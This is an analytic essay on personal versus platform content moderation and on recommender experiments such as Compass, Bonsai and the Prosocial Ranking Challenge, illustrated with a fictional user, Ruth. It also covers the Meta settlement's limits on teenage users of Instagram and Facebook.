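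Users with the "Facts Only" option spent 46 per cent of their time in it and 18 per cent in the standard version, even though it was the default. In the group with political options, Democrats spent 24 per cent of their time on liberal versions and Republicans 25 per cent on conservative ones. Hardly anyone chose more negative news, which took up 2 per cent of the time. The results were similar after the payments for use ended. Chopra and colleagues conclude that people who say they want more factual news do want it and aren't just giving the respectable answer.

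Time spent reading is better evidence of what people want than a survey answer. But the app described "Facts Only" as less opinionated and more focused on the facts, and four minutes a day is little enough that a person could choose and read it just to feel like a sensible reader. The control group provides a check, because each member received one fixed version without knowing which it was or that others existed. After the payments ended, members who had earlier complained about opinionated news used the app more if they happened to have "Facts Only". Since they had not chosen it for a flattering label, this is good evidence that they liked factual news for its own sake. None of the other complaints, such as that the news was too negative or too complex, showed a similar pattern. The control group as a whole spent about as long on negative news as on other news, but reported less satisfaction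 than people who could customise.

Ruth's platform could run a similar test by giving her a slider for political news that stays where she sets it. If she turns it down after three nights, her survey answer may have reflected her colleague's preference rather than her own, or she may have wanted the news but given in to the clips at midnight. If she leaves the slider up for months and reads what it brings her, she wants the news enough to spend her evenings on it, although part of the reason may still be Monday's conversation at the office.

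## Moderation for oneself and for everyone

Ruth changes only her own feed when she turns down political news, but a platform that removes a post takes it away from everyone, including people who wanted to read it. A crude joke about a film star therefore raises three separate questions: whether Ruth wants it hidden from her, whether she wants it hidden from other people, and whether other people want it hidden from her. She might laugh at the joke, think it shouldn't reach teenagers, and have a mother who would rather she never saw it. Her view about teenagers is sincere, but it doesn't show what she wants in her own feed, and her mother's view is an external standard.

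Surveys can easily merge the question of what people want moderated in their own feeds with the question of what they want moderated for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *What People Want From Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* reports research in which people in several countries placed themselves on a scale from 0 (moderation keeps feeds completely free of misinformation) to 10 (users can post anything without restrictions). Someone who wants no false stories in her own feed, but doesn't want the platform to delete them from anyone else's, has no good place on this scale. If she picks 5, she looks the same as someone who wants a moderate amount of deletion.

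### Who should decide

Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, asked 984 US adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. For each category, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they supported platforms removing such posts for everyone. They also rated their support for personal moderation, which lets each user decide how much to filter out of their own view only. Then they had to choose between the two.

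| | At least somewhat support removal for everyone | At least somewhat support a personal setting | Choose the personal setting over removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 72.8% | 69.9% | 52.4% |
| Violent content | 73.1% | 72.6% | 52.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 66.2% | 72.1% | 55.3% |

Many people evidently wanted both. For hate speech, the first two figures add up to 142.7 per cent, so at least 42.7 per cent of respondents supported both. In the last column, only the result for sexually explicit content is clearly different from an even split, since a sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Jhaver and Zhang nonetheless conclude from that column that people prefer the personal setting. That setting was also the only choice for people who wanted no moderation at all, because they could set it to zero.

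Both options in the survey were policies for all users, so respondents never said what they would hide from their own feeds. Someone could favour giving everybody a setting without ever using it. The survey is therefore better evidence about who people think should decide than about what they want to see.

It also shows how much their views depend on what they believe about others. The third-person effect, which W. Phillips Davison named in 1983, is the belief that media content affects other people more than oneself. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that hate speech has a "powerful influence" on their own attitudes and behaviour, and then on other people's. The average rating was 3.89 for themselves and 5.28 for others, and the gaps for violent and sexual content were about as large.

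People who saw a stronger influence on others were more likely to support both removal and personal settings, though the link with personal settings was about half as strong. When they had to choose between the two, they leaned towards removal. For hate speech, each extra point of perceived influence on others multiplied the odds of choosing the personal setting by 0.735, which would lower an even chance to 42 per cent. People who scored above the median on support for free speech had 2.7 times the odds of choosing the personal setting for hate speech, and about twice the odds for the other two categories. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that changing people's beliefs would change their choice.

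Jhaver and Zhang say that the public supports moderation partly because people overestimate how much content affects others. But they measured only people's beliefs about these effects. Adults can't, on average, be less affected than other adults, so some of the answers must be wrong. Respondents may have underestimated the influence on themselves, though, rather than overestimated it on others. They may also have been thinking of children, who were not in the sample. A "powerful influence" also need not be bad, since hate speech might move a reader to oppose it.

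Ruth could vote to remove violent videos because she worries about her nephew. If the platform took that vote as a request to shield her, it would hide war reporting that she wants to read.

### Objecting to other people's filters

Some people want to limit what others can filter out. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 social media users while they tried four kinds of filter on an imitation Twitter feed. The researchers explained that the settings would affect only the user's own feed, but a few participants still objected to other people having them because they thought everyone should be more open-minded. Participants also agreed that notices about missing children and health information should appear regardless of a user's settings.

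Both positions are external standards about what other people should see, rather than what they shouldn't. The sample is too small to show how common these positions are. The researchers chose people who were likely to find the filters useful, so the objections are unlikely to come only from people who don't need filters.

Others applied the idea of open-mindedness to their own feeds. One participant had been troubled by a video of a beheading but didn't want the platform to filter such things out, because people might bring it up at a party anyway. Another worried more about missing something important than about seeing toxic posts. Both had reasons to leave their filters off, so a platform would be wrong to infer from an unused filter that they don't mind violence.

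The way a company presents a control can also change how people judge it. In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool for filtering abuse out of voice chat in games, with sliders for how much misogyny or aggression a player wanted to hear. Many people were outraged that anyone could ask for "most" or "all" of it. Jhaver and colleagues point out that a similar slider on the streaming site Twitch, which ran from less filtering to more, attracted no comparable protest.

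### What an averaged label hides

A filter needs some measure of how bad each post is, and that measure usually comes from other people. For their imitation feed, Jhaver and colleagues used a dataset in which five people had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. They dropped every comment whose highest and lowest ratings were more than a point apart, and averaged the ratings of the rest. This gave clear examples for interviews but discarded the comments on which people differ most, where a personal filter would be most useful. Even among the remaining comments, one participant pointed to two similar insults and couldn't see why the slider treated one as worse.

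A working classifier has to score the disputed posts too. Suppose ten users rate the joke about the film star. Six would hide it and four, including Ruth, would keep it. A classifier trained on the average of such ratings will give the joke a score of about 0.6. If the platform hides everything that scores 0.5 or more, the joke disappears from all ten feeds, which is wrong for four people. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, the joke appears in all ten, which is wrong for six. Any single threshold will be wrong for at least four of them. But if engineers test the classifier against the majority's label, as is common, they will count hiding the joke as entirely correct.

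The obvious remedy is to let each user set their own threshold, which is roughly what a toxicity slider does. A second post shows how far this helps. Suppose that three of the same ten people would hide a before-and-after weight-loss photo, so that it scores 0.3:

| Raters | Crude joke (score 0.6) | Weight-loss photo (score 0.3) | Threshold that gives them what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Hide | Show | 0.5 |
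| One person | Hide | Hide | 0.2 |
| Two people | Show | Show | 0.9 |
| Ruth and one other | Show | Hide | None |

A common threshold of 0.5 gets seven of the 20 decisions wrong, four on the joke and three on the photo. Personal thresholds reduce this to two. The remaining errors affect Ruth and the person who agrees with her, because any setting strict enough to hide the photo also hides the joke. A slider lets users choose how much to filter, but everyone gets the same ranking of posts from mild to severe, which is an average of other people's opinions.

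A separate slider for each kind of content would help Ruth, who could filter weight loss strictly and jokes hardly at all. But the company still decides what belongs in each category. One of Jhaver and colleagues' participants worried that a "body shaming" filter would suppress posts in which fat people write about their bodies with pride. Others pointed out that members of a minority may use a slur among themselves in a friendly way, and would want a filter to catch it only when outsiders use it.

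### Choosing whose judgement counts

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues preserve disagreement among raters instead of averaging their labels. Their model predicts how each rater would label a post, using the text, the rater's past labels and the groups the rater belongs to. Whoever runs the classifier then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half have experienced online harassment. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions into a verdict.

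Who sits on the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose that five of the ten people who rated the joke have experienced harassment, and that all five would hide it, as would one of the other five. On a jury with six people from each group, about seven of the twelve would vote to hide the joke. On a jury with three people who have experienced harassment and nine who haven't, only about five would, and the joke would stay. In a study by Gordon and colleagues, practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14 per cent of the classifier's decisions. That figure measures how often the choice of jury matters, but it can't show that the new decisions were better, because people disagree about which decisions are right.

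Jury learning makes a company state openly whose standards it is applying. Ruth's own feed is still moderated by other people's standards unless the company includes her labels and predicts her answer alone. If she has labelled only a few posts, the prediction will rely on labels from people who resemble her, and it may go wrong as Farah's feed did when it selected posts by neighbourhood.

Users can also build their own filters, the simplest being a list of forbidden words. Jhaver and colleagues' participants found word filters easy to understand but poor at recognising context. An Australian pointed out that a word many people find obscene is often friendly where he lives. Another participant said he could invent 20 or 30 ways to write a blocked word, and a third disliked having to type a racial slur to block it. Some suggested training the filter on examples instead, by marking posts as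 they came across them.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2025), Leijie Wang and colleagues had 37 non-programmers build personal moderation filters in three ways: labelling examples, writing rules, and describing what they wanted to a language model. The descriptions produced the most accurate filters, but participants preferred different methods in different circumstances. With all three methods, they had trouble improving a filter after the first version. Some participants combined methods, for example by adding sample posts to their descriptions.

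With a filter she wrote herself, Ruth could see crude jokes and hide weight-loss photos, a combination no slider allowed. But writing a filter takes effort, and the people who would benefit most may not want to make it. One participant in Jhaver and colleagues' study used social media to "decompress" over lunch and resented the idea of engineering her own feed for free. Another, who comes home from work tired, said he would refuse to click that much. A default setting will therefore determine what many people see, and it would be a mistake to infer that they chose it.

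People who face regular abuse may see the effort differently. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to design an imaginary filtering tool for an app like Instagram. By the last of three survey rounds, all 40 considered personal moderation important for comments, and 85 per cent considered it important for direct messages. Most didn't consider it important for search results, perhaps because users have asked to see those results. Participants mentioned the effort involved when explaining low ratings, but not when explaining high ones.

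The activists' main request was to choose whether a post caught by the filter is removed, blurred, covered with a warning or moved to a folder for later. This came first for comments, direct messages and short videos, and second for the home feed, behind a filter that could distinguish hate speech from posts arguing against it. A review folder lets users check what the filter took away, which addresses the worry about missing something important.

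There are two reasons for caution about these rankings. Luther and colleagues told participants to ignore whether their ideas were technically feasible, so nobody had to weigh a feature's benefits against the mistakes it might make. They also used the Delphi method, in which researchers show people the group's earlier ratings and ask them to rate again. Between the first two rounds, the share of participants who considered topic filters for comments important rose from 67 to 92 per cent. Participants may have thought harder about topic filters, or they may have moved towards the group's view. The method is meant to build consensus, so it is less suitable for finding out what each person wants.

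Users who don't want to build their own filter can use one that someone else has built. Bluesky lets other organisations and individuals run labelling services. A group of film fans, for example, could label posts that give away the ending of a new film. Users subscribe to the services they trust and choose, for each label, whether to hide the posts, show a warning or ignore the label. Bluesky's own moderation service stays on in its official app, so subscriptions there only add to the common rules.

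Subscribing takes much less work than writing a filter, and Ruth knows whose judgement she is relying on. Nichola, the fictional ethicist at Gamaface, similarly proposes that users pick the outside standard that guides them. But a subscriber agrees to a service as a whole and may not notice when its volunteers start labelling things she would have liked to see. She could also subscribe to a service because everyone in her office does.

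### When the user clicks on what she asked to hide

Suppose Ruth sets her filter to hide weight-loss photos. One gets through, and she taps it and looks at it for a minute. A system that learns from behaviour may infer that the filter is too strict and let more such photos through. Ruth may have changed her mind, or she may have acted on the impulse that she set the filter to guard against, in which case loosening the filter would defeat its purpose.

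The platform can't tell from the tap which explanation is right, but one of the two possible mistakes is easier for Ruth to correct. If the platform keeps a filter she no longer wants, she can turn it off in a few seconds. If it loosens a filter she still wants without telling her, it undoes a choice she made deliberately, and she may not know why the photos have come back. It therefore makes sense for an explicit instruction to stand until the user withdraws it, and for the platform to keep clicks on filtered material out of the data that trains her recommendations.

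Blurring filtered posts would give better evidence, since Ruth would have to decide to uncover each one. If she uncovers them every night, the platform could ask her at another time of day whether she still wants the filter. It would still have to interpret her answer carefully. A person may hide weight-loss photos because they make her miserable, or celebrity gossip because her colleague despises it, and would uncover both at midnight. Blurring also makes resisting harder for someone who mainly struggles with temptation, because every blurred square is a reminder of what is underneath. Complete removal is the better setting for her, and she is best placed to know that.

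Material linked to self-harm is harder, because the user's considered judgement may be affected too. Somebody who searches for it may be in danger, but they may also be looking for others who have recovered, trying to understand a friend, or writing about their own past. The error of following an impulse is most dangerous when a system treats such a search as a taste and recommends more of the same. Asking the person won't reliably correct this error, since someone in a crisis may sincerely say they want the material, and may keep saying so for weeks.

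In this case a platform has good reason to act without knowing what the user wants. It can stop recommending material that encourages self-harm, keep stories of recovery available, and offer a way to contact someone who can help. Removing all discussion of the subject would cut off people who are looking for company or advice. One of Jhaver and colleagues' participants appreciated that Instagram put warnings on pictures of severely underweight people without blocking them, which suits an adult who is well but might not suit one who is ill. These measures are paternalistic towards some users, and a company can defend them as protection. It shouldn't claim that they give users what they really want, because it doesn't know what that is. The measures also have a justification that isn't paternalistic, since the same posts reach other vulnerable people.

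### Teenagers, parents and the Meta agreement

A thirteen-year-old's judgement is still developing, and parents have the right and the duty to make some choices for the child. Their authority doesn't show what the child wants, so designers can build a system to protect teenagers and still acknowledge that it applies someone else's standard.

A recent example is Meta's agreement with US states over Instagram and Facebook. The states had alleged that the company designed features that drive compulsive use by young people and misled the public about the risks. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a federal judge entered the agreement as a binding judgment on 26 August 2026, and Meta has six months to change its products. The agreement covers 47 states, Washington, DC, and three territories. Texas reached a separate agreement, according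 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). New Mexico had already won its own case against Meta, and Newsday reported that Florida's attorney general stayed out because he considered the terms too weak.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describe the main terms for users under 18. They divide the decisions like this:

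| | Starting point | Teenager's choice | Parent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time on both apps together | Two hours | Cannot lift the limit | Can lift it |
| Use between midnight and 6 am | Blocked | Cannot lift the block | Can lift it |
| Personalised feed | On | Can choose a feed without personalisation | Can require one |
| Autoplay | On | Can turn it off | Can require it to be off |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. The family has no choice about other terms, such as a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will drop to one hour and the night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am.

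Teenagers can therefore make some of their own settings stricter, but only a parent can relax the limits on time. Neither limit depends on an estimate of what a particular teenager wants. That avoids both errors that recommenders make, but it treats a seventeen-year-old who runs a small business on Instagram like a thirteen-year-old who can't stop scrolling. In Donohue's terms, keeping a child off an app at 3 am is fairly clearly like insisting on the coat. The agreement also lets parents choose a sixteen-year-old's feed, which is closer to choosing the coat's colour.

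Meta says that, under one of the terms, teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The Illinois Attorney General describes this as a mandatory pause. If many teenagers leave at the prompt, that would suggest impulse was keeping them on the platform, as Kleinberg and colleagues argued about such breaks.

Another term will make settings worse evidence of what teenagers want, because parents who use the supervision tools will get updates on their child's attempts to change the protective settings. This may be sensible supervision, but a teenager who knows about it may leave a setting alone to avoid an argument. Meta would then be wrong to treat the unchanged setting as the teenager's preference, just as it can be wrong to treat a public survey answer as a private want.

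The agreement also depends on knowing who is a teenager. Meta will apply teenage settings to accounts it believes belong to under-18s, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. An adult mistaken for a teenager will have to prove their age or get a parent's permission to use Instagram for more than two hours.

### Harms that a personal filter can't prevent

Personal moderation works when the harm comes from seeing the post. If somebody publishes Ruth's home address and urges people to visit, hiding the post from Ruth leaves it visible to everyone who might act on it and makes her less able to protect herself. One of Jhaver and colleagues' participants, a comedian who had received rape threats, wanted to keep seeing threats because they could warn her of an attack offline. The same reasoning applies to intimate pictures shared without consent, to fraud, and to calls for violence. The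 person harmed often isn't the reader, and readers may be happy with what they see. All of Jhaver and colleagues' participants agreed that platforms should remove the worst material, such as calls to violence, for everybody.

Moderating comments under one's own posts falls between moderating for oneself and moderating for everyone. The activists in Luther and colleagues' study wanted to approve comments on their posts before they appeared. This protects the activists, but it also determines what every other reader of the posts sees. It may be justified, since people can reasonably have more control over replies to their own posts than over a stranger's feed, but the justification has to include the interests of commenters and readers.

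Personal filters can also change who joins a community, and so what everyone in it encounters. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, model people who stay on a platform only if it is worth at least zero to them. Each person likes some members' posts and dislikes others'. The platform's filter lets through a fraction λ of the posts that a person dislikes, and b is how much one of those posts bothers them:

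value = posts they like − λ × b × posts they dislike

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pottery forum has 16 regulars who each post once a day, six about glazes and ten about throwing pots. The regulars like all of one another's posts. Four newcomers join and post insults. They enjoy the posts about glazes but are bored by those about throwing, and for them one boring post cancels out one good post (b = 1). For a regular, one insult cancels out ten good posts (b = 10).

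| Unwanted posts that get through (λ) | Value to the first newcomer who joins | Value to a regular if all four newcomers join | Members in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1) | −4 | −25 | 16 regulars |
| Half (0.5) | 1 | −5 | 4 newcomers |
| Three in ten (0.3) | 3 | 3 | All 20 |

With no filter, the newcomers find the forum too dull to join, so the regulars never see an insult. A filter that removes half of what each person dislikes makes the forum worthwhile for the newcomers, and their insults then drive out all the regulars. Only a much better filter lets everyone stay. In this example, a rule against insults would keep the 16 regulars however good the filter was. But Dwork and colleagues show that some communities shrink as personalisation improves even when the platform chooses the best common rule available.

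## Experiments with feeds built on considered preferences

A filter can take celebrity clips out of Ruth's feed, but a recommender still has to choose what she sees instead. Several research teams have built recommenders that aim at what people want on reflection and tested them with real users.

### What people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommending what people ideally want with the usual aim of recommending what they actually want. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

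Khambatta and colleagues then picked ten articles with large gaps between actual and ideal ratings. For each, they trained two random forests, one to predict the actual rating and one to predict the ideal rating. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether they rated a particular article above 60. The forests used only people's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles, so they could make predictions for someone who had never answered a question about ideals.

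In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated those 42 posts and were then recommended one of the ten articles. One group got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, another got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a third got one at random. Participants rated the recommendation, then chose between reading the recommended article and letting the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article whatever they chose, so that the final ratings didn't come only from people who had wanted to read it.

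For many people both models favoured the same article. The main comparison therefore covers the 2,504 people who would have received a different article in the other group. Apart from the choice and the payment, these are average ratings on a 7-point scale:

| | Article chosen for actual preference | Article chosen for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it over a random article | 52% | 40% |
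| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The model based on people's ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model based on their actual preferences was more likely to recommend content about a paternity scandal. People had more fun with what they actually wanted but thought more highly of what they ideally wanted.

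The benefits were modest. Even people who got their ideal article rated how much better off they felt just below the middle of the scale on average, and 60 per cent of them would have preferred a random article. The payments were also hypothetical. In a pilot study, almost half the participants said they would pay nothing, and in the main study the researchers counted any answer above $15 as $15.

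The ten articles also gave the ideal model an advantage. The two models would have picked different articles for 448 of the first 898 people. Those people rated the ideal model's choice about 15 points higher on ideal preference, and the actual model's choice only about 4 points higher on actual preference. The actual model's choices were therefore slightly more appealing but much further from what people ideally wanted. Khambatta and colleagues expect larger effects at companies with far more data. More data may enlarge the effects by improving predictions, but it would also make companies better at predicting impulses, and most articles in an ordinary feed would produce smaller gaps than the ten in the study.

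### Whose ideal?

Khambatta and colleagues conclude that recommenders could nudge people towards "their own unique ideals". But participants had to decide for themselves what "ideally" meant, so Higgins's question of whose standpoint an ideal comes from applies here too. Someone might give finance tips a high rating because she wants to save for a house, or because she thinks a sensible adult reads about pensions.

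The same doubt applies to the questions about benefit. A person who believes finance tips are good for people may report feeling better off after reading some, even if she forgets them by evening. A shared idea of worthwhile reading could have produced much the same results by raising both the ideal ratings that trained the model and the later reports of benefit.

Some results count against this. People in the main experiment never answered the "ideally" question, so they can't have reported a benefit just to be consistent with an earlier answer. They also said they enjoyed the worthier articles less, and most of them turned those articles down, so they weren't always giving the respectable answer. However, people often expect a duty to be less enjoyable than gossip, so the lower enjoyment is as consistent with reading from duty as with a considered preference.

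The answers about payment and future use are better evidence, because someone who only approves of finance tips has less reason to want a monthly supply of them. But nobody actually paid or came back, and the differences were 35 cents and 0.18 points. Khambatta and colleagues also predicted that people would be keener to read similar articles in future if they got the one they actually wanted rather than their ideal one. They found no difference among people who had chosen to read their article, while among the rest, those who got their ideal article were keener. Reading it may have created a real interest, although this too was only a stated intention.

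The results that favoured the ideal articles were all self-reported, while the only behaviour measured, which article people chose, favoured the other model.

A check on the first 898 people strengthens the worry. If everyone had received the single article with the highest average rating, the average actual rating would have been 52.5, and personal recommendations raised this to 59.1. For ideal ratings, they raised the average only from 65.1 to 68.3. Either people's ideals were more alike than their actual wants, or the models were worse at detecting differences in ideals. People could easily share an ideal because most of them would like to be better with money, but a common norm would also make their ideal ratings similar.

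A fourth group in the main experiment, all given the article that people on average rated most ideal, could have helped to settle this. If they had felt just as well off as people with personal recommendations, the benefit would have come from giving people a generally admired article, and matching each person's own ideals would have added little. The random group did worse than both personalised groups on every measure, but that doesn't settle the question, because its recommendations included plenty of articles that few people admired.

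Researchers could also ask people separately what they would be glad to have read and what someone they respect would be glad for them to have read. They could then train a model on each set of answers and measure how often the two models recommend different articles. A month later, they could ask people who had read finance tips whether they had used any of them.

### Reflecting while scrolling

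Learning what happens when people live with a feed built around their considered preferences takes more than one recommendation. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried such a feed in *Compass*, a paper for the UIST conference on user interfaces, using a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. They wanted people to reflect while they watched, because few people leave a feed to adjust its settings, and those who do tend to forget about the settings afterward.

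Suppose Ruth installs Compass, types "pottery tutorials" and marks it as something she wants more of. A language model turns her phrase into a rubric, a short list of the kinds of video that count, such as demonstrations of throwing and tips on glazing. YouTube loads several videos in advance, so Compass can examine each one before Ruth reaches it. Another model writes a description of the video from its title, other details and three still images. Compass then converts the description and the rubric into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are.

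If the similarity is high, the video counts as pottery. If it is close to the threshold, Compass shows a prompt during the video to find out whether Ruth wants more like it. For example, if she taps yes on a video about the history of porcelain, Compass adds ceramic history to the rubric, so she doesn't have to think of the category herself.

Compass also suggests new preferences. If Ruth watches several celebrity clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest a preference to avoid them. It also occasionally summarises what she has been watching and suggests preferences based on that.

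Compass changes what YouTube recommends to Ruth by simulating her activity. If fewer than 6 per cent of her videos over the past 48 hours match something she has asked to see more of, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender can then learn her considered preference from this activity. If the recommender is slow to respond, Compass inserts a pottery video directly when she swipes. It also deletes videos she has asked to avoid before they appear.

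Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Over ten days, participants completed up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version without prompts. Both versions hid videos people had asked to avoid, but the version without prompts steered YouTube towards a preference when someone created it, and did so again only if they went back and pressed a button.

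| | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos people had asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Simulations of the user's behaviour, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The 0.14 comes from a single refinement by one of the seven people. Another forgot the system existed. People found the two versions about equally easy to use, and Compass did not make their feeds measurably less varied.

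With groups this small, one or two unusual people can move an average a long way. The differences in the table were still statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But the small groups make it hard to interpret the measures that showed no significant difference. For example, Compass users gave higher ratings when asked whether their time was well spent, and a larger trial might find a real benefit or none. Some participants may also have wanted to please researchers they knew.

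The 49.3 per cent is the share of videos that matched preferences users had entered, which is what Barua and colleagues mean by content that users wanted to see. Compass is designed to raise that share, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. Refining the preferences could also raise the share without changing the feed, because a rubric that covers ceramic history as well as tutorials will match more videos. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since Compass feeds matched people's preferences well from the start and the gap narrowed over the sessions. Compass's constant steering of YouTube is a better explanation.

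### Do the prompts suggest what to want?

Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements inside the feed and added 18 of their 80 preferences there. The prompts clearly got people to say more about what they wanted, but if people construct preferences when asked, as Slovic argued, the prompts may also have helped create those wants.

This is more of a concern because Compass bases many of its suggestions on what the user has been watching. After a week of watching clips at midnight, Ruth might see a summary with celebrity news near the top and a suggestion to see more of it. If she taps yes because it is easy, Compass will record an impulse as a written preference, then search for celebrity clips and like them on her behalf. Her agreement would look like a considered choice to anyone who examined her settings.

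In defence of Compass, people wrote most of their 80 preferences without a suggestion in the feed, and they could delete any they disliked. They also became about three percentage points less likely to reject prompts with each session. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions were improving, but people may also have got used to accepting them.

A future trial could separate these explanations by including a few suggestions unrelated to the user's viewing. If people accepted those about as often as the others, much of what they said they wanted would be coming from the prompts. Researchers could also ask about each accepted preference again a few weeks later, away from the feed, to see which ones people still endorsed.

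The prompts may also limit what people reflect on. Participants nearly always wrote preferences about topics, such as "Beatles History" or "Champions League", often after seeing a video or hearing about an event. They seldom wrote about variety, pace or compulsive use, even though Compass showed them summaries of their viewing. Ruth's wish not to want another clip is about how she watches as much as what she watches, and it isn't obvious how she would include it in a list of topics.

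### From a paragraph to a ranking

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) let users explain what they wanted in more detail. The system, developed at Princeton for Bluesky, builds a new feed from a user's written description and ignores their clicks.

Suppose Ruth tells Bonsai, "Pottery tutorials, a bit of political news, no celebrity gossip." A language model suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and other people's feeds, and splits her description into things to include and things to limit. She can edit the sources and both lists. Bonsai then collects recent posts from the sources, and the model scores each one for relevance from 0 to 10. Posts she strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts she prefers get 5 to 7, and posts on topics she didn't mention get 3 or 4. Posts she wants less often get 1 or 2, and those she never wants to see get 0 and are removed.

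To order what remains, Bonsai ranks the posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity. It measures popularity as likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies. Each post earns points for its place in each ranking, and Ruth decides how much each ranking counts by choosing a style such as "Focused" or "Trending". In this invented example, first place in a ranking earns two points, second place one and third place none:

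| Post | Relevance | Hours old | Popularity | Total if relevance counts 8, recency 1, popularity 1 | Total if relevance counts 2, recency 2, popularity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pottery tutorial | 9 | 30 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Report on the budget vote | 6 | 2 | 130 | 11 | 12 |
| Photo of a stranger's cat | 4 | 10 | 240 | 3 | 14 |

The first set of weights gives Ruth the tutorial she asked for, while the second ranks a cat post first because other people liked it, even though she never mentioned cats. Bonsai ignores her own impulses, but a user who weights popularity heavily can still get a feed that depends on other people's impulses.

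El Malki and colleagues studied 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, who used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds in total. They interviewed the users before and after this period. Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They rated 70 per cent of the posts relevant or perfectly relevant, and thought that 7 per cent should have been excluded. These figures measure how well Bonsai followed the instructions, but only the interviews give evidence of whether the instructions described what people wanted.

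In the interviews, several people described feeling freer with Bonsai. One had been careful about what to like or reply to on other feeds, because each action might bring more of the same. With Bonsai, liking a friend's post was just friendly. Another felt that not following certain academics would make them "a bad member of the community". Someone who follows people out of politeness gives an ordinary feed misleading evidence about what they want to read. A feed built from a private description avoids this particular pressure, because a person can follow a colleague without having to read the colleague's posts.

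However, writing down their preferences made some participants uncomfortable. One wanted to see less about a political conflict because it was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. Another knew that ordinary feeds already created an echo chamber for them, but felt bad about writing the rules for one. Both might have been more comfortable scrolling past the posts. Their reluctance may reflect a duty they accept by their own standards, or a fear of being the sort of person who looks away. Either way, a written description can leave out something a person wants, even when it matters to their health.

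Some wants are also hard to put into words. One person found it difficult to describe their sense of humour. Another said that choosing a feed was more of an experience than something they could describe. Several suggested combining descriptions with examples or ordinary behaviour, which would make the feed easier to build but would let some impulses influence it again.

Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. Five were content with their first feed after a few edits and didn't think more work would be worth it. The other six had expected more from their first feed, and either stopped using it or started another. One of them had asked for posts from local people, but Bonsai had no data on where anyone lived. The study had no comparison group, and academics are probably more comfortable than most people with describing their interests in writing.

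### When researchers choose the goal

Bonsai lets users choose the aim of their feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), researchers chose the aims and tested them in an experiment with 9,386 people, who didn't know which version of the feed they had. Participants installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. The researchers chose two of these, and expert judges chose the other three from entries to a competition.

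| Ranker | What it did | How it judged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Classifiers trained on people's ratings of online comments |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | The same kind of classifiers |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the parties | A language model, with thresholds that the team set |
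| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties | A language model's estimate of what average Republicans and Democrats would value |
| Add News | Inserted news related to the user's interests | Experts' ratings of news sources |

None of these rankers estimated what Ruth would want on reflection. Diverse Approval came closest to ranking by anybody's wants, but it relied on a language model's guesses about two average partisans, which the team did not systematically check. Challenging Stereotypes inserted a post only if a model judged that it wasn't too "frivolous", meaning that it had enough informational value. A celebrity clip would very likely have failed that test, but the ranker left clips already in the feed alone.

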